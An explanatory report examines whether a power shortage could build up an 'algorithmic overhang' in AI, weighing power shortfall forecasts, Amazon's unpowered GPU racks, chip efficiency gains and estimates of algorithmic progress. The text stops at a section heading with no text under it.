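# Algorithmic Overhang During a Power Shortage and Its Release When New Capacity Arrives

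## Compute, algorithms and the overhang argument

An electricity shortage could produce an algorithmic overhang in artificial intelligence. When developers lack the power to run more chips, researchers can still look for methods that get more out of each chip, and some of these methods may reach their full benefit only on more chips than the shortage allows. Once new power plants or grid connections come into service, developers would combine the improved software with a sudden addition of hardware, and AI systems could advance further in a few months than in the years before. Regulators, safety researchers and the public would then have less warning of a dangerous capability than under steady growth.

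The overhang argument combines two bodies of work. One is an older discussion of "hardware overhang" in AI forecasting, where "overhang" has several incompatible meanings. The other is a set of economic models that treat AI progress as the product of chips and algorithms. No published study appears to test the combined argument from end to end, so it helps to examine its parts separately, starting with chips and algorithms.

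### What compute is and where it goes

Compute is the amount of calculation available for AI. Analysts measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication, or by the number of chips running. The common unit for counting chips is the H100, an Nvidia AI processor, and other chips are counted as fractions or multiples of it ("H100-equivalents"). One H100 costs about $30,000 and performs around 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP a second, according to *GATE* (2025), a model of AI's economic effects from the research institute Epoch AI.

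A developer uses compute for experiments, training and inference. In experiments, researchers test ideas at various scales, generate artificial training data and train models that never reach the public. Training then adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers inside a neural network, until the model performs well. Inference is running the finished model for users. The compute needed for training does not grow with use, because a developer can copy the finished parameters onto any number of machines, but every use of the model takes more compute.

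Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between research and inference. Epoch AI also estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, based on press reports of the company's own projections. Final training runs take a small part of the research budget. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts their share at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax. The totals for Z.ai and MiniMax, both Chinese developers, come from their stock-market filings. These estimates have wide error bars and measure spending, not FLOP. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a higher share of the FLOP performed.

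These proportions matter in a shortage because a developer can change them even when its total compute is fixed. With the same number of running chips, it can still enlarge its biggest training run by taking compute from experiments or from serving customers.

A chip draws electricity for as long as it runs, but for decades that was a minor concern. Engineers could shrink transistors and lower their voltage together, so each generation did more work with manageable changes in power, a pattern called Dennard scaling. *The Rise of “Watt’s Law”*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, explains that this scaling faltered in the mid-2000s, when voltage could fall no further without leakage, noise and unreliable circuits. Manufacturers responded by spreading work over more cores and then moving it onto specialised accelerators such as the H100.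 More performance now tends to require more electricity as well as more spending on chips.

OpenAI is the only leading developer to have disclosed its compute over time in units of electrical power. Its fleet drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that these figures correspond to about 103,000, 386,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or 1.9, 1.6 and 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. Power rose between nine- and tenfold while compute rose about 17-fold, because newer chips do more work per watt. These ratios are uncertain because Epoch AI modelled the chip counts partly from the power figures, using assumptions about which chips OpenAI had.

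A chip cannot run until its building and power supply are ready. Chips waiting for either are nicknamed "dark GPUs", after the graphics processing units that AI accelerators developed from.

### Algorithmic progress and effective compute

Algorithmic progress, or software progress, is any improvement in methods that lets a developer reach the same result with less compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic efficiency, *A*, as the inverse of the training compute required for a given level of capability, so *A* doubles when the requirement halves. As a simple gauge, the paper uses the training compute needed to predict text as accurately as GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI language model. That requirement fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, an efficiency gain of about 2.5 times a year. *GATE* cites earlier studies in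 which the compute needed for a fixed benchmark score halved every 9 to 16 months, equivalent to an annual gain of 1.7 to 2.5 times. Both measures track how much compute developers need to repeat an old result. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that a fuller account would include what models can do beyond predicting text, and whether the gains depend on the scale of the training run.

Multiplying the two quantities gives effective compute:

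*E* = *A* × *C*

Here *C* is physical compute and *A* is algorithmic efficiency relative to some starting date. If a developer runs 100,000 chips and a year of research doubles *A* from 1 to 2, the same chips can do what 200,000 would have done with the old methods, so *E* doubles. *What a compute-centric framework says about takeoff speeds* (2023), Tom Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, uses this equation to forecast AI progress. In Davidson's illustration, one FLOP with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software.

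Two features of the equation bear on a power shortage. The first is an asymmetry that *GATE* makes explicit: a better algorithm raises the yield of every chip already running, whereas a better chip design helps only with chips that a developer has yet to install. Then there is the question of what *C* consists of. Davidson breaks the effective compute of the largest training run into software, FLOP per dollar and dollars spent. When electricity is the limit, dollars no longer set the pace, and a more natural split is

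effective compute = software × FLOP per unit of energy × energy used.

A power shortage fixes only the last term. Physical compute stays flat only if the middle term also stays constant, or nearly so.

Effective compute is a convenient simplification, as its users acknowledge. *GATE* leaves out the quality and availability of training data, and notes that a single number cannot capture improvements that vary across scales of computation. The notation in the papers is also easy to misread. Cunningham and colleagues use *C* for AI capabilities and *T* for training compute, while *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses *E* for experiment compute.

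Effective compute measures what goes into an AI system, so forecasters need a separate measure of what comes out, and several use the time horizon. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, defines the 50% time horizon in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* as the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, at which an AI agent is expected to succeed half the time. It reflects how difficult a task is, not how long a system can work unattended. The measure is based mainly on software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and METR regards values above 16 hours as unreliable with its current task set.

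### What "overhang" means

In every use of the word, something useful already exists and waits for a missing partner. Writers disagree about which thing is waiting.

AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang*, a reference page on AI forecasting, describes a situation in which enough chips to run many powerful AI systems already exist by the time somebody develops the software for one. Because a trained model can be copied freely, its owner could switch those chips to running it, and there would probably be a large number of powerful systems soon after the first. AI Impacts contrasts this with the case where the software arrives while the hardware to run it is still expensive, so powerful AI is rare and expensive at first. The stock of chips that someone might divert is large. Epoch AI estimates the world's AI computing power at around 20 million H100-equivalents, and OpenAI's share of the operational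 supply at the end of 2025 at only 10% to 15%.

Other people use the term more narrowly. In the forum post *Taboo “compute overhang”*, Zach Stein-Perlman reports asking friends what "hardware overhang" meant and getting different answers, most commonly that the world already has enough hardware for human-level AI. Stein-Perlman considers this definition useless. The discussion beneath the post explains why: very little hardware would be enough with arbitrarily good algorithms, so a claim about sufficient hardware is uninformative unless it specifies the algorithms. Stein-Perlman would say that a compute overhang exists to the extent that developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs, but mainly advises avoiding the term or defining it at every use.

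OpenAI's GPT-5 illustrates that definition. OpenAI had multiplied training compute by about 100 with each numbered generation of GPT, but it did not do so for GPT-5. Data-centre construction continued, so available compute grew relative to the size of training runs, and Epoch AI concluded that training compute could start scaling rapidly again. In an analysis of lengthening lead times for new compute, Epoch AI estimated that even if total compute grows slowly, leading developers might keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another one to two years by giving training a larger share of their compute.

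"Overhang" can also refer to algorithms that nobody has found yet. One comment on Stein-Perlman's post describes how a few easily found insights might suddenly let someone build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that matches people across intellectual work, with much less compute than the largest training runs to date. The discussion also separates overhangs before AGI from those after it. After AGI, the overhang is the gap between the first such system and the more intelligent one that AI-assisted research could soon produce with the same training compute. The commenter admits that this is hard to reason about because nobody knows how long the insights would take to find. Another participant listed seven things they used the word for and suspected that there were more.

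Steve Newman's *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (Second Thoughts, 2026) uses "overhang" more broadly, for everything the AI boom had ready to draw on, including chip factories that could switch products, digital text, and office work already done on computers. Newman expects these reserves to run down over the next few years and thinks demand for compute already exceeds supply. In debates about pausing AI, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) describes the "overhang worry" as the danger that faster catch-up after a pause adds risk.

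Algorithmic overhang under a power shortage consists of the gains from algorithms developed during the shortage that developers cannot fully realise until more compute can run. It reverses the AI Impacts definition of hardware overhang, because the algorithms exist and the running hardware is missing. AI Impacts contrasts hardware overhang with the case where software is ahead of affordable hardware. Algorithmic overhang starts from that case and adds a rapid expansion of hardware. It also differs from the stock of undiscovered insights, because researchers already have these methods and lack only the machines to use them fully.

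An algorithmic overhang can coincide with an overhang in Stein-Perlman's sense. If developers kept buying chips during the shortage but could not power them, then just before new capacity arrived they would have both unused hardware and underused methods, and the largest training runs could grow quickly.

### The argument in five premises

In this section, a power cap is a period in which available electricity, rather than chips or money, limits how much compute can run. The release is the arrival of new power that ends or loosens the cap. The argument has five premises and a conclusion.

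| Premise | Where the test comes |
|---|---|
| 1. A power shortage holds usable compute roughly flat. | How far a power shortage holds AI hardware flat |
| 2. Algorithms keep improving in the meantime. | Whether algorithms keep improving on fixed hardware |
| 3. Some of the gain stays unrealised until compute grows. | What new capacity does to algorithms already in use; Algorithms whose advantage grows with compute |
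| 4. New capacity arrives in large, sudden amounts. | How quickly new power becomes working compute |
| 5. Developers can use it at once. | How quickly new power becomes working compute; What pauses, export controls and other technologies show about catching up |
| Conclusion: progress jumps, and warning time shrinks. | What a shortage and its end do to warning time |

Premise 1 concerns a developer's whole fleet. It is compatible with a growing largest training run, for the reason given above, but it requires that chips gain little in calculations per unit of energy while the cap lasts. Complaints of scarcity are easy to find. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, for example, connects the usage limits on Claude with a possible deeper squeeze on chips, power and data centres. But for the premise to hold, electricity must be the limiting input, and the shortage must be severe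 enough to stop growth.

Premise 2 depends on which inputs algorithmic research needs. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker assume that experimental compute is the only input that matters, partly because this is plausible and partly because it simplifies their model. When experimental compute is held flat in their model, algorithms keep improving, but the percentage gain shrinks each year if ideas get harder to find. Their assumption also rules out a software-only intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI algorithms at an accelerating rate without additional hardware. In the baseline model of Cunningham and colleagues, human researchers and AI systems improve the algorithms while training compute stays fixed. Experimental compute enters only in a more detailed version of the model, as a possible bottleneck.

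Premise 3 is the least obvious of the five, and the equation *E* = *A* × *C* does not by itself support it. If a better algorithm raises the yield of every running chip, developers collect the whole gain during the shortage and nothing is left waiting. Something has to hold part of it back. Cunningham and colleagues show what that could look like with a deliberately extreme formula, in which the benefit of better algorithms stops wherever compute stops. Carried over to the notation used here, it reads *E* = min(*A*, *C*) × *C*, where "min" takes the smaller of the two numbers. Return to the developer with 100,000 chips, count that fleet as 1, and let the release double it after research has doubled *A*:

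| | *A* | *C* | *E* if gains arrive in full (*A* × *C*) | *E* if gains wait for compute (min(*A*, *C*) × *C*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cap | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| End of the cap | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| After the release | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

Effective compute ends at 4 in both columns. In the first, it doubles during the shortage and again at the release. In the second, it stays flat during the shortage and quadruples at the release. The step, which is the factor by which effective compute rises at the release, is larger than the increase in hardware only in the second column. A scale-dependent gain is an algorithmic improvement whose advantage grows as more compute is used. The more real improvements are of this kind, the more overhang a shortage can build up.

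Whether new capacity counts as "sudden" under premise 4 depends on the size of the existing fleet and how quickly the capacity arrives. If a developer running 1.9 gigawatts, as OpenAI did at the end of 2025, gains one gigawatt within a month, its power grows by about half. If the same gigawatt arrives in equal instalments over two years, it adds roughly 2% of the original fleet each month, which would look like ordinary growth, and slow by recent standards.

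New electricity provides more compute only when chips, cooling and networks are ready, and more compute produces a more capable model only after a training run. Premise 5 is that these delays are short. Forecasting models tend to omit them. The listed limitations of Davidson's framework include ignoring the lag between developing an AI system and deploying it, along with other delays. The premise also has a less demanding form, because a developer can use new compute to serve more users with an existing model, or to start more experiments, long before it finishes training a new one.

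If all five hold, AI progress after the release would be discontinuous. The size of a discontinuity is the number of years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. Warning time is the interval between the first credible sign that a dangerous capability is coming and its arrival. Sudden increases in what models can do are a concern because they leave less time to put technical and social safeguards in place, as Cunningham and colleagues argue in their discussion of accelerating AI.

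The argument weakens in different ways depending on which premise fails. If premise 3 fails, the release still brings a jump, but only as large as the new hardware alone would produce. If premise 4 fails, the same gains arrive gradually. If premise 1 fails, there is little to release, because compute never stopped growing.

Premise 3 also affects what an outsider could notice before the release. In the last column of the table, effective compute is 1 at both the start and end of the shortage, although the algorithms have become twice as good. Someone who judged progress by the performance of the best models would see no improvement over those years, and could not tell from that alone whether a developer's research had stalled.

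## How far a power shortage holds AI hardware flat

Data centres can run short of electricity because a region has too few power plants to meet peak demand, or because it has enough plants but lacks the lines, substations and approvals needed to supply a new site. In the United States, the lack of connections is the more immediate problem. TechRepublic's *Will AI Data Centers Overwhelm the Power Grid?* describes data centres being built faster than local plants and grid links, which causes regional bottlenecks even though the country as a whole generates enough power.

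Generation is short in places too. Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* reports that PJM, the largest US grid, which serves an area between Chicago, New Jersey and North Carolina, could not buy enough future generating capacity in 2025 to meet its projected demand. It still describes delivering power to where customers need it as the more fundamental problem. The difference affects how a shortage ends, because a new substation can bring one campus most of its supply at once, while a new power plant eases a regional shortage for every customer on the grid and data centres get only a share of its output.

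A national shortage is also a poor guide to what a particular developer can run. In October 2026 the investment bank Morgan Stanley wrote that new data-centre power was going to "a handful of large, credit-worthy players", according to The Tribune's *AI race may depend more on access to power, infrastructure*. The bank expected the largest technology companies and specialist cloud providers to account for about 94% of the world's new data-centre capacity in 2026, and for 57% in 2028. Smaller companies could therefore stop growing in a year when the biggest ones expand quickly. Developers can also lease capacity from each other. A table from Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of the Colossus 1 data centre and SpaceXAI, a rival developer, as its owner. Such a lease lets one company run more hardware without adding to the total electricity supply.

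### Racks that arrive before the power

The most detailed evidence that power sometimes limits how much AI hardware can run concerns Amazon. In October 2026, Business Insider reported on internal emails from August in which Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud-computing business, expected to receive about $5 billion of Nvidia GB300 racks that month and about $3 billion a month afterwards. Each rack is a liquid-cooled cabinet of 72 GPUs that can require up to 142 kilowatts, according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon Is Buying Billions in AI Chips It Can't Turn On*. Under a process called Early Rack Receipt, AWS takes ownership of racks before their destination is ready, and it was keeping some in warehouses because certain sites lacked the power to run them. Infobae adds that some sites had floor space but no electricity for more racks, and that at least one AWS team had no clear way to move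 the incoming racks into data centres.

Amazon described keeping finished hardware close to its destination as "best business practice" and rejected the claim that AWS lacked an overall deployment plan, but it did not say how much equipment was unused. Báo Mới's *Amazon mua máy chủ AI hàng tỷ USD* notes that the dollar figures are for expected deliveries. Nobody outside the company therefore knows how many racks have arrived, how many are waiting, or for how long.

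At a rough estimate of $4 million a rack (an assumed price, not one from the emails), the August delivery would be 1,250 racks, which need nearly 180 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, can already supply about 1,037 megawatts to its computing hardware. If every August rack stayed off, the missing power would be about a sixth of that capacity. If deliveries continued at $3 billion a month for a year and none of the racks could be powered, the gap would grow by about 1.3 gigawatts, more than New Carlisle's capacity.

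Estimates for the whole industry are much weaker. Ed Zitron, a critic of the AI boom, suggested in September that $200 billion to $300 billion of chips might be in storage or without power. Amazon has not disclosed quantities, so nobody can check this against even one company's stock. Chips can also sit unused for reasons other than a lack of electricity. *What are dark GPUs* (Singh, 2026) lists unfinished buildings and faulty system design, and a new grid connection would not bring those chips into use.

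The Amazon case also shows that a company can keep growing while it is short of capacity. AWS's revenue grew 37% in the second quarter of 2026, its fastest rate in 18 quarters. Yet Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that even with $220 billion of capital spending, the company could not meet all the demand for its capacity in 2026, and perhaps not in 2027.

### Morgan Stanley's shortfall forecasts

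The most widely quoted numbers on the US shortage are Morgan Stanley's forecasts, which the investment bank writes for investors and has revised several times. Only some versions subtract the power expected from "time-to-power" solutions, which are ways to get electricity without waiting for the grid, such as on-site gas turbines, fuel cells and former Bitcoin-mining sites that already have a connection. The table collects figures from Finance.ua's *До 2028 року ШІ та дата-центри спричинять дефіцит 44 ГВт електроенергії*, Morgan Stanley's *Energy Markets Race to Solve the AI Power Bottleneck* (2026), Lichtenberg's *‘Capital alone no longer clears a site’* (2026), and CNA's *Nvidia, Broadcom shielded as AI power crunch hits chip supply chain*.

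| Forecast | Period | Shortfall before workarounds | Shortfall after workarounds | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | to 2028 | 44 GW | about 13 GW (20% of need) | Finance.ua |
| February 2026 | by 2028 | about 49 GW | | Morgan Stanley |
| August 2026 | 2026–2028 | 38 GW | | Lichtenberg |
| September 2026 | through 2028 | | 32 GW (34% of need) | CNA |

The February figure measures the gap in "available power access" and appears to exclude workarounds. The figure before workarounds has fluctuated, while the figure that accounts for them more than doubled in ten months.

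If the earlier shortfall of 13 gigawatts was 20% of the need, the bank expected data centres to require about 65 gigawatts and get about 52. If the later shortfall of 32 gigawatts is 34% of the need, they require about 94 and get about 62. These totals are rough, because the percentages are rounded and the bank may have changed what it counts, but they suggest that the supply forecast rose and that the shortfall widened because expected demand rose faster. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts to run at once, including cooling and other overhead. A great deal of growth is still possible even if supply falls 34% short of what developers want.

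Demand forecasts are also uncertain, because developers announce more than they build. The governor's office in Texas counted more than 474 gigawatts of pending grid-connection requests, about 90% of them tied to data centres. That is several times the national need implied by Morgan Stanley's percentage, so most of those requests probably will not lead to finished data centres this decade. The Uptime Institute, a data-centre advisory body, tracks more than 350 announced campuses of over 100 megawatts. In *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026), it expects developers to build half of them and half of those to reach their planned power, so only about 25% of the planned total would be used.

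Morgan Stanley does not expect foreign capacity to close the gap. In October it lowered its forecast of the US share of world computing capacity from 60% to 55% but kept the 32-gigawatt shortfall unchanged, according to The Tribune's *Morgan Stanley cuts US global computing share forecast to 55 pc*. The bank also thought the cumulative shortfall could widen to 68 gigawatts by 2029. Its November estimate of delays was milder, with about five gigawatts of US capacity slipping into 2029 and the big cloud companies largely keeping to their spending plans, according to EconoTimes' *Morgan Stanley Sees Five Gigawatts of U.S. Data Center Capacity Moving* (2026). Both estimates can be right, because the five gigawatts is capacity that opens late, while the 32 gigawatts is the gap between demand and supply.

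### Growth in operating capacity

Forecasts of a shortfall have to be weighed against the power capacity developers have actually switched on, which has grown fast. Since mid-2024 the capacity of the largest single AI data centre has doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. The capacity of OpenAI's campus at Abilene, Texas, grew from about 300 megawatts in April 2026 to 824 megawatts in November. Epoch AI estimates such figures from satellite images, permits and company statements, and expects about 80% of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Average consumption is typically 60% to 80% of capacity.

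Epoch AI's figures for individual sites are better evidence of growth than its totals, because the totals also rise when researchers add sites to the database. On 27 November the database covered 96 sites with 15.1 gigawatts of computing hardware, and three days later it covered 99 sites with 15.7 gigawatts. Part of that increase was new or newly confirmed capacity, since the estimate for SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis rose from 946 to 1,246 megawatts. Another part came from the added sites.

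One series does contain something like a plateau. Epoch AI's table of record-holding sites, compiled around June 2026, shows Colossus 2 taking the lead in July 2026 with the equivalent of 1.1 million H100 chips. No other site overtakes it until October 2027, when a Google site reaches 2 million, and two more sites reach about 3.5 million and 3.7 million by January 2028. The record therefore stays flat for 15 months, then more than triples in three months. But the series covers only the largest site, and its dates come from construction schedules that may slip for reasons unrelated to power. Colossus 2 has also since grown to about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, so the stretch is no longer flat. A developer with several sites would see much less of a plateau across its whole fleet.

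The International Energy Agency (IEA) found that electricity consumption at AI-focused data centres jumped 50% in 2025, and it projects that consumption will triple between 2025 and 2030. Tripling in five years means growing about 25% a year, which is half the 2025 rate but still rapid. The research firm Gartner forecasts that consumption at all data centres will grow 26% in 2026, even though it considers power availability a binding constraint, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI servers will consume more power than conventional data center hardware*.

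On-site generation is the main reason to expect growth to continue where the grid is full. The largest campuses in the Uptime Institute's survey plan to build their own off-grid supply, and Morgan Stanley expects more developers to move to hybrid or off-grid power. But satellite tracking shows that many of the on-site gas projects are still at an early stage, according to IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. On-site equipment also has difficulty keeping up with the large, rapid swings in AI data centres' power demand.

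"Slower growth" therefore fits the evidence of late 2026 better than "flat". Even the slowdown is mostly a forecast, because power at the largest sites was still rising in November. Epoch AI argued in December 2025 that power is less of a bottleneck than people think, and nothing in the operating data so far contradicts this. A flat period would probably require several things to go wrong together, such as on-site generation failing while many local authorities refuse new sites. Morgan Stanley's base case has no national moratorium on data centres, though the bank warns that local opposition rises disproportionately with project size. However, a small developer that cannot secure a site or a lease could face a flat cap now.

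Money might also become the limit before electricity does. Amazon's trailing 12-month free cash flow fell from minus $7.6 billion in June 2026 to minus $42.4 billion in September. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists a June analysis that found the capital spending of five large cloud companies was on track to overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. It also lists an August study of Anthropic, which concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. If financing did run short, new power plants would release very little of the overhang, because developers could not afford the chips to use the added power.

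### More compute from the same electricity

Even if a developer's power stays flat, its compute can grow, because the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40% a year, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's records for single sites are consistent with this. The computing capacity of the largest site doubles every seven months (about 3.3 times a year) and its power capacity every ten (about 2.3 times a year), so its compute per unit of power grows about 1.4 times a year.

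How much of this a developer with capped power captures depends on how quickly it replaces its chips. The table compares two developers with the same fixed power supply and a starting compute of 1, assuming each year's new chips are 40% more efficient than the previous year's. One replaces the chips on a quarter of its power each year, oldest first, and the other always runs the newest chips everywhere.

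| Years into the cap | No replacement | A quarter of the power each year | Newest chips everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.40 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.34 | 1.96 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.78 | 2.74 |

Under a three-year cap, compute could therefore stay flat or nearly triple, and the middle column is the most plausible. A shortage makes replacing old chips more attractive because better chips could use the same power to do more. But replacement also faces practical obstacles. A rack of 72 current GPUs needs around 150 kilowatts, and Nvidia's next design, Rubin, will eventually need about 300, according to the Los Angeles Times. Conventional data-centre racks need 25 to 40. Buildings designed for older racks may need new cooling and wiring first, and the developer has to pay to replace chips that still work.

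Existing sites differ considerably in how much compute they get from a megawatt. Epoch AI estimates that New Carlisle's 1,037 megawatts run the equivalent of 818,000 H100s, while Abilene's 824 megawatts run about 1,019,000. At Abilene's ratio, New Carlisle would have over 50% more compute on the same power. The margins of error are wide. The gap probably reflects different chips, since Amazon installs its own Trainium processors at many sites, while Abilene is an Oracle site serving OpenAI.

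Cutting overhead offers smaller savings. Nvidia says that around 30% of the power flowing into data centres does not go to AI work, and much of it goes to cooling and to losses between the grid and the chip. A study by Nvidia and the equipment maker Vertiv, which both sell the hardware involved, found that liquid cooling can raise a data centre's energy efficiency by 15%. Raising average use from 70% to 80% of capacity would increase running compute by about 14%, although some of the unused capacity is down for unavoidable maintenance.

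A developer can also move power between uses. The spending estimates for OpenAI imply that final training runs use roughly 5% of its fleet, so moving another 10% of the fleet from serving customers would triple their compute without new chips or electricity. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, and a developer can make only a limited number of such transfers, because each one leaves fewer chips for customers, who fund the business, or for experiments, on which better algorithms may depend.

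Local shortages matter less if a training run can use several sites at once. In October 2025 Epoch AI described a hypothetical 10-gigawatt run spread over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, although it expected developers to build multi-gigawatt campuses before resorting to this.

With these adjustments, new and better models could appear throughout the shortage, and some of the compute that the overhang argument places at the release would already be in use.

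### Unpowered chips as a second overhang

Chips that a developer buys but cannot power form a hardware overhang, which multiplies any algorithmic overhang. For example, a developer might run chips with 1 unit of compute, store chips with another 0.5 units during the shortage, and double its algorithmic efficiency over the same period. If the algorithmic gains take full effect immediately, powering the stored chips raises effective compute by 50%, from 2 to 3. Under the extreme formula, which caps the gain from algorithms at the growth in compute, powering them raises effective compute from 1 to 2.25. The stored chips contribute a factor of 1.5, and the algorithmic gains they unlock contribute another 1.5.

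Stored chips fall behind new ones. Nvidia has promised more powerful chips about once a year. If work per watt improves 40% a year, a chip stored for one year does about 71% as much work per watt as a new one, and a chip stored for two years does about 51%. This matters most if electricity is still scarce after new power capacity arrives, because a developer would then rather use that power for the latest chips and leave the old ones in storage. The old stock adds its full computing capacity only if electricity becomes plentiful or new chips are hard to get. Turnover can keep stored chips from getting old. If Amazon installs its oldest racks first as sites open, its warehouses might hold a large stock that is never more than a few months old.

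Buyers may also stop adding to their stock of unused chips. Morgan Stanley warned in October that customers who cannot deploy chips could postpone deliveries or cancel orders, with makers of memory and optical components most exposed. A developer that did so would have few chips in storage when new power capacity arrived, and would then have to wait for factories that had cut production in the meantime.

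## Whether algorithms keep improving on fixed hardware

Researchers keep working during a power shortage, but the overhang argument also requires their methods to keep improving at a useful pace while the number of running chips stays flat or rises slowly. Algorithms have improved quickly in the past, but over a period when training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year, a figure that Cunningham and colleagues cite. There appears to be no published measurement of algorithmic progress at a large developer whose compute had stopped growing.

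### How fast algorithms have improved

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) is the starting point for most later work. It used more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate that the compute needed to reach a fixed score halved about every eight months, so efficiency nearly tripled each year. The estimate covers pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, but not post-training, the later stage that improves how the model reasons and follows instructions.

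Studies of newer models mostly find faster progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models that matched an earlier capability with less compute, and finds a median gain of about ten times a year. It has few data points, and individual results range from 2 to 400 times a year. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds gains of 16 to 60 times a year among models from 2023 to 2025. By contrast, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds a gain of only 1.6 times a year when the training data and model size stay the same.

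| Source | Gain per year | Range | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6× | | Fixed data and model size |
| Ho and colleagues | about 2.8× | 1.5× to 64× | Pre-training, 2012–2023 |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | 3.5× | 1.9× to 37× | Inferred from time horizons |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 10× | 2× to 400× | Direct comparisons of models |
| Epoch AI | 10× | 2× to 50× | Best guess for all training, February 2026 |
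| MIRI | 20× | 2× to 200× | Expected catch-up progress over the next year |

The ranges are not strictly comparable, since some are statistical intervals and others are personal judgements. The range for Ho and colleagues was recalculated later with updated data. Anson Ho, who led that study, now considers the evidence for any particular number shoddy. In his Epoch AI essay, he explains that developers rarely publish their training compute, and that one of his own papers assumed all developers had equally good software at any given time. A critic has argued that dropping this assumption could make the estimated rate up to nine times slower.

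Some of this progress would be of little use to a leading developer under a power cap. MIRI's figure is for "catch-up" progress, or how quickly the compute needed to repeat an existing result falls. Developers often achieve this by distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Distillation reduces the compute needed for a capability that somebody already has, but it does not let the leader go beyond its own best model with the same compute. The leader could still use it to serve customers with fewer chips, which would free some for research.

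Other gains should continue fairly well under a cap. Ho thinks that better training data accounts for much of what researchers have been calling algorithmic progress, and he notes that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data. Developers can get much of that improvement with money and skilled people, without a larger electricity supply. He also observes that models improved over the year to February 2026 although training compute grew little, probably because of better data. This is the closest thing to a natural experiment on premise 2, but an imperfect one, because the industry's total computing capacity kept growing quickly and developers had more chips for experiments.

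### A model in which experiments drive progress

Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so a cap could slow them down even if they never run out of ideas. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* puts this into two equations. One links compute and algorithms to what a model can do:

*Y* = *F*(*A* × *C*)

Here *Y* is the 50% time horizon, *A* is algorithmic efficiency, *C* is the compute used for training, and *F* is a function whose shape the equation leaves open. The other, the research equation, describes how quickly algorithms improve:

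d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*<sup>1−β</sup> × *X*<sup>λ</sup>

The left side is the speed at which *A* rises, ∝ means "is proportional to", and *X* is experimental compute (*E* in the paper). The exponent λ sets how much additional experimental compute speeds up progress. If λ is 0.5, four times as much experimental compute doubles the speed of progress. The exponent β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, *A* drops out of the right side, so each month of research adds the same amount to *A*, which is a shrinking percentage of the total.

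If experimental compute grows at a steady percentage rate, the growth rate of *A* settles at λ/β times that rate. If training compute grows in step with experimental compute, the growth rates of both terms inside *F* are proportional to the growth rate of the developer's research compute. Over 2019–2025 the time horizon and compute both grew at roughly constant rates, which implies that *F* is a power law, meaning that each doubling of effective training compute multiplies the time horizon by the same factor. The growth rate of the time horizon is therefore proportional to that of compute, so if compute growth halves, time-horizon growth halves too.

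Whitfill, Snodin and Becker tested the power law on two families of openly available models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models within a family differ mainly in compute and have nearly identical training methods, so comparing them isolates the effect of compute. The researchers plotted time horizon against training compute on logarithmic scales for 30 combinations of model and benchmark, then fitted a single slope with a separate starting level for each group. This slope explained 90.6% of the variation within the groups (a "shared-slope R²" of 0.906). The largest models did somewhat worse than the line predicted, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same amount of text, which is too little for the biggest. Adjusting for this raised the R² to 0.949. The estimated slope was about 0.45, which means that doubling training compute with unchanged algorithms lengthens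 the time horizon by about 37%.

This support is modest because it comes from two model families and most of the time horizons are estimates from other benchmarks. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker measured Llama's time horizons directly, but less carefully than METR usually does. Some levelling-off remains at the top even after the adjustment. The more serious gap for a power shortage is that the test covers only the function *F*, not how algorithms respond when experimental compute stops growing. That response is an untested assumption in the research equation.

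Their forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. In that scenario, AI systems complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if compute keeps growing at its old rate. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. If returns to compute diminish, as the levelling-off may indicate, even the one-week milestone is delayed by seven years instead of two. The calculation is mainly illustrative, and it assumes that spending slows but compute keeps growing.

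### What the research equation implies under a cap

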